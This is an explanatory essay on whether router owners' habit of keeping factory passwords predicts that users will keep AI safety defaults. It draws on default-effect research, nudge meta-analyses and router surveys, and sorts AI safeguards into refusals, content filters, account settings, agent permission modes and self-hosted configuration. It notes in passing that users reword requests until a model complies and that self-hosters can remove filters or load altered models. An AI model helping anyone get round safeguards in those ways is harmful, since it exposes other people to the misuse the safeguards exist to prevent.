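# Do unchanged router passwords predict that users will keep the safety defaults of AI products?

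## What would it mean for AI safety defaults to be "rarely changed"?

A default is the setting in force when a user has made no choice. Home routers, which connect a household's phones and computers to the internet, ship with dozens of defaults, including a password that protects the router's own controls. AI products also ship with defaults, some of which exist to prevent harm, such as a chatbot declining certain requests or a coding assistant asking for approval before it runs a command. How many people leave these safeguards on matters because a safeguard that most users remove in the first week protects few of them. Routers have been in homes far longer than chatbots, so they offer a longer record of how people treat defaults, though that record may not predict what users will do with AI safeguards.

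Broadband Genie, a British comparison site, surveys broadband users about their routers. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reported that 81% of respondents to the site's 2025 survey had kept the default administrator password.

The strongest version of the argument starts with how easy it is to change a router's default password. It takes minutes, costs nothing and benefits the owner, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it first among the steps it asks households to take in *Module 5*. Most owners still don't do it, and the reason seems to lie more in people than in routers. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes a default as an option "realized unless the decision-maker actively chooses otherwise", and says it is effective because people prefer the existing state and weighing alternatives takes effort. That explanation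 isn't specific to routers, and the people who own routers also use chatbots. If they don't change a setting that puts them at risk, they are unlikely to go looking for one that protects them, so on this argument AI safety settings will stay where the developer put them.

Regulators already reason from the same premise. In guidelines on protecting minors on online platforms, the European Commission (2025) cites evidence that users tend not to change default settings and concludes that platforms should set minors' accounts to the highest level of privacy, safety and security. It adds that platforms should not activate AI chatbots automatically for minors. The UK's data protection regulator says in ICO's *Default settings* that children's default privacy settings must be protective because many children will accept whatever they are given.

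The argument has a plausible mechanism, and official bodies have made similar arguments. Its first problem is that "rarely changed" can refer to any of three quantities.

### Persistence, change rate and default effect

Persistence is the share of users or devices still on the shipped setting at a given time:

*persistence = devices on the shipped setting at that time ÷ all devices in use at that time*

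The change rate is the share of those on the shipped setting who leave it within a stated period:

*change rate = devices that leave the shipped setting during the period ÷ devices on it when the period began*

The default effect is how much more often people hold an option when it is the default than when another option is:

*default effect = share holding option A where A is the default − share holding A where B is the default*

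The first two are related through time. If 2% of users change a default setting each month and nobody returns to it, persistence after *n* months is 0.98 to the power *n*, which gives 78% after one year and 48% after three. So a setting that few users change in any given month can still be off for most of them before they replace the product. Some users do return to the default. For example, a factory reset restores a router's original settings, including the default password, even if the owner changed it years before.

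The default effect needs something that persistence does not, namely a second group with a different default. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 routers, 900 with Wi-Fi encryption switched on and 100 with it switched off, and chance alone decides which buyer gets which. A year later the (invented) count looks like this:

| Shipped with | Devices | Encryption on after a year | Encryption off after a year | Persistence |
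|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Encryption off | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 945 | 55 | 86.5% |

Persistence is high, with 865 of the 1,000 devices keeping the setting they shipped with. The default effect is five percentage points, because encryption ended up on in 95% of the 900 devices that shipped with it on and 90% of the 100 that shipped with it off. These buyers wanted encryption, and the default only saved most of them the trouble of switching it on. If just 20 of the 100 had switched it on, persistence among the 900 would still be 95%, but the default effect would be 75 points.

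With only two options, the default effect equals the share of people who keep the first option when it is the default, plus the share who keep the second when it is the default, minus one. A survey of people who all received a factory password measures only one of those shares, so it can't show whether they kept the password out of inertia or because they were content with it. The difference matters because people who kept it out of inertia will probably leave a chatbot's settings alone too, while those who were content with it will keep the chatbot's settings only if they happen to suit them.

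### What a stranger needs to get into a home router

Four router settings matter here. The SSID is the name a Wi-Fi network broadcasts to anyone in range. A factory-set name often reveals the manufacturer or internet provider, as in "Linksys-7890" (Broadband Genie, 2024). The Wi-Fi password lets a device join the network. Encryption scrambles the data sent over the air between device and router, and how well it does so depends on the protocol. CISA considers only WPA3 and the AES version of WPA2 safe, and tells owners of routers limited to older protocols to ask for an upgrade or consider buying a new router. The administrator password opens the management page, where anyone who has the password can change the other three settings.

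A stranger normally has to get past the Wi-Fi password before the administrator password matters. For *Exposed by Default*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues bought 40 home routers and recorded the settings an inattentive owner would have after setup. None had a port open to the internet by default, so to reach the management page, a stranger must first get onto the home network, either over Wi-Fi or through a device in the house already infected with malware. On ten of the 40, however, the Wi-Fi password was also the administrator password by default, so a visitor who knew the Wi-Fi password could also log in as administrator.

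An unchanged default password leaves a router more exposed if other routers have the same one. A shared default password is the same on every unit of a model, and anyone can look it up. *Owning Your Home Network* (2015) examined ten routers on sale in Germany in 2013 and found default logins that seemed to be identical across each manufacturer's products; one router required no login. A unique default password differs from unit to unit, and the manufacturer often prints it on the label. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) found both kinds among factory Wi-Fi passwords. One model's password was the brand name followed by 12345, while two Linksys models had passwords of ten random-looking letters and digits.

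*How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023), from the US agency CISA, describes intrusions into industrial controllers that shipped with a four-digit password widely known from public forums. It calls relying on customers to change such passwords "insufficient" and asks manufacturers for setup passwords that are unique or expire. UK law goes further. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires that once a product has left its factory state, its password be either unique to that unit or chosen by the user. Passwords that just count upwards, such as "password1" and "password2", do not qualify as unique.

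An owner who keeps a good unique password has therefore done little wrong. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) raised this objection to the Broadband Genie survey, noting that internet providers supply most British home routers and that those tend to come with randomly generated passwords. Changing one can even weaken security. The routers that Ye and colleagues tested required little of a new Wi-Fi password beyond a minimum length, and a string of eight digits would be a poor replacement for a random password.

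### Five kinds of AI safety default

"AI safety settings" is a looser category than "router password". At least five different things go by the name, and different people control them.

| Kind | Who sets it | Who can change it | By what step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, such as refusals | The developer, in training | The developer, or anyone who holds a copy of the model | Further training |
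| The provider's content filters | The company that serves the model | Often the operator, within limits | A setting in a console or in the request, sometimes after the provider approves |
| Account settings | The company that runs the app | The user, a parent or a workplace administrator | A switch in a menu |
| Agent permissions | The maker of the agent | The user, a project or an organisation | A keystroke, a launch option or a line in a settings file |
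| Configuration of self-hosted models | The model's publisher and the makers of the software that runs it | Whoever runs the model | Editing the configuration, dropping a filter or loading an altered model |

Calling trained behaviour a "default" is a stretch. A refusal applies when the user has made no choice, but an ordinary user has no setting that turns it off. Some people reword a request until the model complies, but this works only within that conversation and doesn't change the model. Operators, the businesses or administrators who configure a model for others, have somewhat more control, because developers let them write standing instructions that loosen or tighten some behaviours. If trained refusals persist among ordinary users, that is weak evidence of inertia. The same is true of any account setting that a platform locks, as the European Commission suggests platforms consider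 doing for some minors.

Content filters are separate programs that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it returns. A company that offers a chatbot can often change these filters, but the chatbot's users usually cannot. Because one company's decision applies to all of its customers, the share of companies that change the filters may be very different from the share of people affected by those changes.

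Account settings are the closest equivalent to a router's management page, because most people could open them but may never have done so. They include the parental controls that OpenAI introduced for its chatbot, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* calls a welcome start.

Self-hosters run a downloaded model on hardware they control. They don't have a provider's filter unless they install one, so a self-hoster who leaves the defaults unchanged may keep the model's trained refusals but have no filter.

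Agent permissions govern AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by editing files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, several people can influence the permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second AI model reviews actions instead. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, whereas older ones started some customers in Manual. The settings files still call Manual mode "default", although most interactive sessions no longer start in it. A user can switch modes with Shift+Tab during a session or set a starting mode in a settings file. A project's settings can override the user's, and an organisation can forbid auto mode altogether. Another mode skips permission prompts, but the user has to enable it deliberately,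 and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments.

A user who leaves auto mode may be choosing more oversight or less. Switching to Manual returns approvals to a human, while switching to the mode without prompts removes even the automated reviewer. A plain change rate counts both as departures from the default, so any figure for agents has to separate them.

### Inertia that harms and inertia that protects

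Keeping a shared factory password exposes users to attack, while keeping an AI safeguard lowers their risk, so the same inertia has opposite consequences. If 95% of users kept the default in both cases, 95 in every hundred routers with a shared password would accept a login that anyone can look up, and attackers benefit from having so many targets. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, grew by trying a fixed list of passwords on one device after another. Among AI accounts that start with a safeguard on, 95 in a hundred would be covered, and the concern would be the other five, who are unlikely to be a random sample. Some will have turned the safeguard off because it interfered with harmless work, and others because they meant to cause harm. The second group can hurt people who never touched the setting.

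AI safety defaults also inconvenience users more than unchanged router passwords do. An unchanged password causes its owner no trouble on an ordinary day, but a refusal withholds something the user has just asked for, and a permission prompt interrupts the work every time it appears. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so users can change the setting as soon as it interrupts them. This weakens the argument that people who do not fix a setting that endangers them will hardly touch one that protects them, because the protective setting may give them a reason to change it several times an hour.

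Routers also have protective defaults. A router that ships with modern encryption switched on protects an owner who has never seen the management page. The encryption can also be inconvenient. If an old laptop can't handle the newer protocol, for example, the owner may be tempted to allow a weaker one. The encryption setting is therefore a closer comparison than the password for an AI safeguard that users can switch off.

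## What does research on default effects say about when people keep a default?

Much of the research on defaults concerns pensions, insurance and organ donation, where a form or an employer's rule determines what happens to people who do nothing. These choices matter more than a router setting, but researchers could compare groups that faced different defaults, which a survey of router owners doesn't allow.

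### Pension savers and organ donors

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement account into which they pay part of their salary. Before 1 April 1998, employees had to sign up. From that date, the company automatically enrolled every new employee at 3% of pay and put the money into a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. Anyone could opt out or choose a different rate or fund at any time.

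Among employees who had been at the company for three to 15 months, 86% of those hired under automatic enrolment were in the savings plan. At the same stage, 37% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up, were in it, so the default effect was 49 percentage points. The default contribution rate and fund had an even larger effect. Some 61% of the new employees were saving exactly 3% of pay, all of it in the money market fund, compared with 1% of the earlier employees. Since so few people chose this combination for themselves, its popularity among the new employees can hardly reflect their preferences.

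In the best-known experiment on defaults, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. According to the summary in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 82% agreed to donate when being a donor was the default, 42% when not being a donor was the default, and 79% when there was no default and everyone had to choose.

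The default effect here is 40 points. When people were donors by default, 82% stayed donors. When they were non-donors by default, 58% kept that default and 42% agreed to donate. The donor default changed few decisions, because 79% chose to be donors when there was no default. The non-donor default lowered consent by 37 points compared with the neutral question, even though fewer people kept it. Broadband Genie's figure for unchanged router passwords could come from either kind of default, one that changes few decisions or one that changes many.

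Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that consent rates in this comparison were in the high nineties where people had to opt out and in the tens where they had to opt in. However, countries differ in many other ways, and consent on a register does not always lead to a transplant. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donation from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, a much smaller gap than the one in consent. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the later evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives* and found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out policies, but concluded that the default is one factor among many.

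### Effort, endorsement and ownership

Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms for default effects. They can operate together, but each would lead different people to keep a default, and for different lengths of time.

| Mechanism | Why people stay | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Switching takes time and thought | More people stay when switching is harder, and some leave later, once they get round to it |
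| Implied endorsement | People read the default as advice from whoever set it | More people stay when they trust that party, and the default sways even people to whom it does not apply |
| Ownership | People treat the default as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss | More people stay when the default feels like the existing state of affairs, and time alone does not loosen its hold |

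Effort can't fully explain why people keep defaults, since the organ-donor experiment found a 40-point gap even though people could change their answer with one click. But effort does seem to explain much of what happened to the pension package. Madrian and Shea found that 92% of automatically enrolled savers had the full default package at the start and 57% had it after 15 months. If savers left at a steady rate, about 3% of those still on the default changed it each month. Choosing a savings rate and dividing money among nine funds is hard, and we would expect this drift if people put the task off and then got to it at different times.

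The best evidence that people treat a default as a recommendation comes from employees the new default did not cover. Some people who had joined the company before April 1998 signed up for the plan only after the change. They had to choose their own investments, yet they were much more likely to choose the money market fund than colleagues who had signed up earlier. Madrian and Shea think some of them took the company's choice for newcomers as advice.

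Employees treated membership of the plan differently from the package. Nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at about 85%. That was higher than the rate among even the longest-serving employees, who had had years to sign up. This fits the ownership account, although Madrian and Shea attributed most of the difference in participation to procrastination by people who had to sign up for themselves. They thought that many employees had wanted to save all along, and that the default spared them a complicated decision.

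Under the same default, the same people mostly stayed in the plan, but a growing share changed how they saved. Those who changed part of the default often kept the rest. Among automatically enrolled savers who had altered their contribution rate or investments, about 30% still had all their money in the money market fund, five times the share among earlier employees. A single persistence figure would not show these differences, nor would it for an AI product that ships with several safeguards.

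### How large the effect is, and how much it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each comparison set a group for whom an option was the default against a group who had to opt in to it, so it measured the default effect and not persistence. The common scale was Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices *d* comes from the two shares:

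*d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂*

Here *p₁* is the share who take the option when it is the default and *p₂* the share who take it when it is not. The average was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. If half of people would take an option unprompted, a *d* of 0.68 means that 81% take it when it is the default. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the average gap was 27 percentage points. (Columbia Business School's summary of the work has people choosing the default "27 percent more often", but the paper gives an absolute difference.)

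On the same scale, the default effect is about 0.86 in the organ-donor experiment and about 1.07 for enrolment at the company Madrian and Shea studied. These two most-cited examples therefore show stronger effects than the average study.

The results also vary widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose an option less often when it was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that about 98% of this variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a new default, such as one in a chatbot.

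They then looked for features that might explain why the studies' results differed. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer choices, such as buying a product, and weaker effects in environmental ones. Effects were also stronger when the design made the default look like a recommendation or the status quo. There was no detectable difference between online, laboratory and field studies, or between choices that benefited the person making them and choices that benefited someone else. With all these features in the model, about 92% of the variation still reflected unexplained differences between studies.

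Surprisingly, Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that the effort of switching made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence, because the studies seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Few had measured how much each mechanism mattered, so two raters judged its likely importance from each study's design. Governments do vary the effort required. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers interventions that make a behaviour easier or harder, found the largest average effect among those that worked through effort, at 0.52 against 0.28 for all interventions. The result from Jachimowicz and colleagues is therefore not a good reason to conclude that people are just as likely to turn off a safeguard when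 it takes five menus as when it takes a single key.

The strength of people's preferences may matter more than any factor in the model. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults have less influence on people who care about the outcome, and that this could be why environmental defaults were less effective, but they had no data to test this. The organ-donor experiment shows why the direction of preferences matters too, since a default can change little when most people would have chosen that option anyway.

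White and colleagues propose another explanation, that defaults have more effect when people decide quickly. In their first experiment they gave 122 people a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with donating as the default for half of them. Some later experiments gave certain participants only two seconds to choose. Across the series, making donation the default raised donations when people decided quickly but had little or no effect when they took longer. Ten cents is a very small stake, however. Two earlier studies also found that time made no difference, though White and colleagues object that both gave everyone too long. Haste may strengthen a default, but it isn't necessary for a large effect, since White and colleagues' own examples include pension enrolment, where the default has a large effect even though people decide slowly.

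Some defaults have backfired. White and colleagues cite a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, in which 75% accepted when they had to opt in and 52% when vaccination was the default. They also cite a study of consumer products in which the default put off shoppers who were sceptical of the seller. The shoppers' reaction fits the endorsement mechanism, because people who distrust a seller have reason to avoid what it recommends.

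### The dispute over publication bias

Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so an average of published studies can overstate an effect. In 2022 this bias led to a public dispute over nudges, which are interventions that steer people without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Nudges include defaults, reminders, labels and rearranged cafeterias.

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43, with moderate publication bias. *How well do nudges work*, a summary of the research, notes that nudges that change the structure of a decision, a group that includes defaults, did better than nudges that supply information. The spread of results also suggested that about 15% of nudges might backfire.

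Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their method fits many statistical models, each with its own assumption about which results go unpublished, and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

| Average *d* (95% interval) | All nudges | Nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults |
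|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) |
| Corrected, all results | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Corrected, most precise results only | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

The paper's title is stronger than its findings on structural nudges, the group that includes defaults. For nudges that inform or assist people, the analysis found evidence that the average effect is zero. For structural nudges, Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. The full set of results fits an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, while the most precise results alone fit a nonzero effect about three times better. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, the two corrected estimates imply that a structural nudge would raise that share to 56% or 61%. Either would be a useful gain for a public-health agency, but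 both are far below the 81% implied by Jachimowicz and colleagues' average.

In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 for nudges as a whole, but they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. Goldstein, who had run the organ-donor experiment with Johnson, was a co-author. They based the exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, without a new calculation, so it is only as reliable as that meta-analysis.

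Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias in two ways. With one method, they estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing and that including them would raise the average to 0.80. With the other, they found no clear sign of bias. They advise caution about these results because the studies differ so much. They did not use the kind of model that Maier and colleagues later applied.

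Replication Index's 2026 reassessment, *What is the Effect of Nudging*, disputes the near-zero averages because the models used to correct for publication bias assume a bell-shaped spread of true effects. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, and most of those are small. A bell curve centred near zero can fit that pattern only if many negative results went unpublished. The published results would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any did harm. Using only the positive results, the reassessment estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It also estimates that 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact replication.

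That is a good reply to anyone who thinks nudges never work, but it helps less with prediction, because someone about to introduce a new default doesn't know in advance whether it will be among the positive results. The reassessment also gives no separate figure for defaults. A newer and larger synthesis doesn't settle the matter either. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. Its average effect for nudges also became indistinguishable from zero after correction. Pooling more interventions of different kinds makes the average more precise but no more informative about any one of them. The methods blog Data Colada called the Mertens meta-analysis typical and extended its criticism to meta-analysis in general.

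The average of 0.68 is therefore probably too high, though nobody in this dispute has shown by how much. The claim that defaults can have large effects is more secure, because it doesn't depend on an average. Madrian and Shea compared successive groups of employees at one company and found differences of 49 and 60 points, which are too large to be a product of selective publication. Publication bias does leave doubt about whether other defaults have effects that large.

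### How the effect fades

The best long-run evidence also comes from retirement saving, and it shows a smaller effect of defaults than early research did. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic contribution increases, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from each employee's first year, as early research did, suggests that the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues included what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6% of income.

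Two of their four reasons apply only to pensions. Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. The other two reasons could apply to almost any default.

The effect of a default can shrink even when most people who were given it keep it, because people without the default catch up. Employees who had to enrol themselves raised their contributions faster than those whom the firm had enrolled. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment climbed from about 55% in their second month to 80% by their twentieth. Similarly, shipping a router with encryption on may make a large difference in the first month and a small one by the third year, if owners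 of unencrypted routers gradually switch encryption on.

The other reason is that people leave the default. Under automatic escalation, a firm raises an employee's savings rate on set dates, usually once a year, unless the employee objects. Earlier research had estimated that about 85% of employees accepted the increases, mostly by counting who had opted out before the first one was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether the increases took place. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the default on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment firm Vanguard, at about 60% even after three years. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their own sample were more aware of each date than those in the Vanguard plans.

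If they are right, people are less likely to keep a default they notice. Plan membership at the company Madrian and Shea studied barely changed after the first month, when the deduction had become a routine line on a payslip. Escalation, by contrast, increases the deduction at intervals. When people are repeatedly reminded of what a default takes from them, they have more occasions to leave it, and more of them do.

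Britain is a counterexample. Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs didn't increase significantly when its minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%. But opting out also became more expensive over the same period, because anyone who did so gave up the employer's share, which rose from 1% of income to 3%.

### Firms that gain when people leave

In most of these studies, whoever set the default was content for people to keep it. Lauren Willis, an American legal scholar, argued in 2013 that defaults fail when a firm stands to gain from moving people off them. White and colleagues cite her work among the failures of defaults in financial decisions. Her main example is overdraft fees. Since 2010 a federal rule has barred American banks from charging a fee when a cash-machine withdrawal or one-off debit-card purchase overdraws an account, unless the customer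 has already agreed to the overdraft service. Customers who do nothing are therefore protected, but banks earned a great deal from these fees and had plenty of opportunities to ask customers to agree.

Willis argues that such a firm can use each mechanism against the default. It can make switching easier than staying, for instance by asking customers again and again until they agree. It can recommend switching, and many customers will hear the bank's advice without learning that a regulator chose the default. It can also present keeping the default as a loss, by warning customers that they are about to lose their overdraft cover. The people most likely to accept are those who overdraw often, whom the rule was meant to protect. Pension defaults last in part because employers and fund managers have no comparable reason to talk savers out of them.

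Nobody campaigns for profit to get households to change their factory passwords, so router owners seldom face this kind of pressure. AI companies' position is less clear. Unlike the banks, they choose their own safeguards, and a public failure would hurt them. But they also earn more when people use their products more, and a safeguard that slows people down discourages use. Claude Code offers auto mode inside a permission prompt, so users see a way to avoid the prompts just when they are most annoying.

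### Conditions for a default to last

People are most likely to keep a default that already suits them. That explains why 82% kept the organ-donor default, but this is the least interesting kind of persistence, since the same people would have chosen that option anyway. Defaults have more influence on people who have no firm view. These people will probably keep a default if they never think about it, if the alternatives are complicated, and if they trust whoever set it. They are even more likely to keep it if they would lose something by leaving, as British savers would have lost their employer's contributions. The evidence on haste is thinner, but people seem to favour the default when they decide quickly.

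People tend to leave a default when it has a drawback they notice, especially if the drawback recurs and opting out is quick. They also leave when someone they deal with regularly keeps asking them to and profits if they do. Most defaults that people would not have chosen lose users over time. Savers abandoned Madrian and Shea's default package at 3% a month, a rate at which half would be gone in just under two years.

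A router's administrator password meets nearly all the conditions under which people keep a default. So do some AI safeguards, such as a privacy or content setting in a menu the user never opens and whose effects the user never notices. A permission prompt keeps reappearing, so it is more like automatic escalation of retirement contributions, which fewer than half of employees accepted the first time it took effect.

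## How often are factory passwords and Wi-Fi settings left in place?

Broadband Genie has surveyed British broadband users about their routers four times since 2018. Each time, more than four in five said they had never changed the administrator password.

| Survey | Never changed the administrator password | Never updated the firmware (the router's built-in software) | Never changed any setting |
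|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 82% | 86% | 51% |
| 2022 | 84% | 88% | Nearly half |
| 2024 | 86% | 89% | 52% |
| 2025 | 81% | 84% | 47% |

Powell (2018) reported the first survey, of 2,205 adults, for Broadband Genie. It found that 18% had changed their router's factory password, so the title of the Tom's Guide article about it, *The One Router Setting Everyone Should Change (But No One Does)*, was an exaggeration. Broadband Genie (2022) found little improvement after four years, and in the latest survey, of 3,242 people, the share was only one percentage point higher than in the first.

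The fall from 86% to 81% between 2024 and 2025 is larger than chance would normally produce in samples this size. But Broadband Genie recruited the 2024 respondents from its own users, and the mix of people who use a comparison site can change from year to year. Age alone makes a large difference. ISPreview reported that in 2025, 62% of people aged 65 and over had never changed a router setting, compared with 47% of all respondents.

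In the same survey, 53% of respondents had changed at least one router setting, but only 19% had changed the administrator password. So about two thirds of those who had changed a setting had left that password alone.

Users changed the Wi-Fi password more often than any other setting. Bolivar reports in *Brokers urged to address router security gaps in UK homes* that 31% had changed it and 15% had changed the network name. Effort doesn't easily explain this pattern, because changing the Wi-Fi password means reconnecting every device in the house, an average of 12, while changing the administrator password affects none of them. More likely, people change the Wi-Fi password because they use it. They type it into new phones and read it out to guests, which is a nuisance when it is a string of random characters. Most people never need the administrator password.

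The reasons people gave for leaving their settings alone also suggest that effort isn't the main obstacle. In ISPreview's *Survey Warns Many UK Broadband Routers Open to Security Threats* (2018), 48% did not know why they would need to change anything and 34% did not know how. By 2025, 73% did not know why and 22% did not know how. Fewer people said they did not know how, but almost as many as before had kept the administrator password.

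Broadband Genie's figure only approximates persistence, because it is a share of people and persistence is a share of devices. Someone who changed the password on an old router can truthfully answer yes even if their new router still has its factory password, which makes the survey understate persistence. Someone else may answer no because a partner changed the password, which makes the survey overstate it. The survey doesn't show which error is larger.

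### Surveys in which most people had changed their passwords

ISPreview (2017), a broadband news site, asked 1,384 of its readers similar questions the year before Broadband Genie's first survey. Only 24% still had the default administrator password, and 92% knew how to open the management page. Both surveys took place in Britain less than a year apart, so most of the 58-point gap must come from differences between the respondents.

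*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey, estimates that 91% of its respondents' routers run on default settings. Yet 53% of those who took the survey in Chinese and 69.6% of those who took it in English said they had changed both the Wi-Fi password and the administrator password. These results seem contradictory, and sampling matters here too.

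The 91% is an inference about settings in general. Ye and colleagues assumed that routers keep their defaults if a technician installs them or if they work as soon as the owner plugs them in. They counted everyone as running on defaults except people who had set up a router themselves and did not mostly accept the default settings. They identified these people with a question about how respondents configure new IT equipment in general. The 91% therefore includes people who accepted most settings but chose two new passwords, and people who changed both passwords after the technician had left.

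Even on these assumptions, 91% looks too high. Of the 359 respondents who had a router of their own or one from a provider, 114 owned their router and had set it up themselves. Only 55 of those 114 said they mostly accept defaults, and subtracting the other 59 leaves at most 84% of the 359. Either percentage could be a fair guess at how many routers still have most of their factory settings, but neither measures how many still have their factory password.

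For passwords, it makes a large difference who set the router up. Adding the Chinese and English answers together gives these results:

| Who set up the router | Respondents | Changed the administrator password |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 128 | 84% |
| A technician | 206 | 45% |
| Nobody, because it worked when plugged in | 19 | 37% |
| All | 353 | 59% |

(In the English survey alone, these counts imply that only about half had changed the administrator password. The 69.6% who changed both probably leaves out people who answered "I don't know".)

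In Ye and colleagues' sample, 41% had not changed the administrator password, against 81% in Broadband Genie's latest survey. Internet providers supply most British routers, so fewer British owners have to set one up, but this explains only about 15 of the 40 percentage points between the two figures. If nobody in Ye and colleagues' sample had set up their own router, and the other two groups had behaved as they did, about 56% would have left the password unchanged.

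The rest probably comes from who took part and what the researchers asked them. Ye and colleagues sent the questionnaire to people they knew, who passed it on to their own acquaintances. Of the 392 respondents, 321 answered in Chinese and 71 in English. More than 40% in each group had studied or worked in IT, and 63% of the English group had a master's degree or a doctorate. Two thirds of the English group lived in Hong Kong or Macao, so their answers are a poor guide to habits in Britain or America.

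The survey also asked whether people had "set up or change[d]" the administrator password. Many routers ask the owner to create one during setup. An owner who did so would answer yes, but would never have had a default to keep or reject. The people in the organ-donor experiment who were required to choose had no default either.

Respondents may also have overstated how much they do. When Ye and colleagues asked people how they configure new equipment, about 43% of those with no IT background chose the first answer listed, which was that they read the settings and change what they think appropriate. The researchers suspect that some chose it because it came first. Some people may also confuse the two passwords. For an ordinary British household, Broadband Genie's 81% is probably closer to the truth than 41%, though its sample isn't random either.

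### Tests of the devices themselves

Researchers can check devices directly instead of relying on people's memories. *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (Cui and Stolfo, 2010) reported that, of 3.9 million devices whose login pages were open to the internet, 540,435 (13.8%) still accepted the factory password. These results are dated, but the differences between kinds of device are still instructive.

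| Kind of device | Devices checked | Still on the factory password |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise network equipment | 1,689,245 | 2.0% |
| Home networking equipment | 445,147 | 7.7% |
| Equipment issued by internet providers | 1,362,347 | 27.0% |
| Office appliances, such as printers | 132,991 | 41.2% |
| Video-conferencing units | 43,349 | 55.4% |

The 7.7% for home equipment is far below any figure in the surveys, largely because Cui and Stolfo could only check devices that were reachable from the internet. The 40 routers that Ye and colleagues later tested had no ports open to the internet by default. If routers in 2010 were similar, the home routers that Cui and Stolfo could reach often had owners who had already changed the settings, and those owners are more likely than most to have changed the password. Cui and Stolfo also checked only models with a well-known shared default password,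 which excluded devices with unique ones.

Households had little influence on the 27% rate for provider-issued equipment. Two internet providers in Asia, which ran large numbers of identical devices, accounted for more than 300,000 of the devices on factory passwords, over half of the total. If either company had set its own password before shipping the devices, the worldwide rate would have fallen noticeably without customers doing anything.

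Enterprise equipment such as firewalls was the least likely to still have its factory password, presumably because somebody's job is to maintain it. Printers and video-conferencing units were much more likely to, although many of them also belonged to organisations with IT staff. Cui and Stolfo found more than 44,000 print servers of one brand still using factory passwords, in 2,505 organisations. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough if nobody thinks the device needs securing.

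*Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner* describes a later scan in which Cui and Stolfo found factory passwords on 1,134,535 of 5,652,358 devices, or 20.1%. The researchers had rebuilt their system since the earlier scan and kept adding device types to it, and the later scan covered 44% more devices, so the result doesn't show that people had gone back to their defaults.

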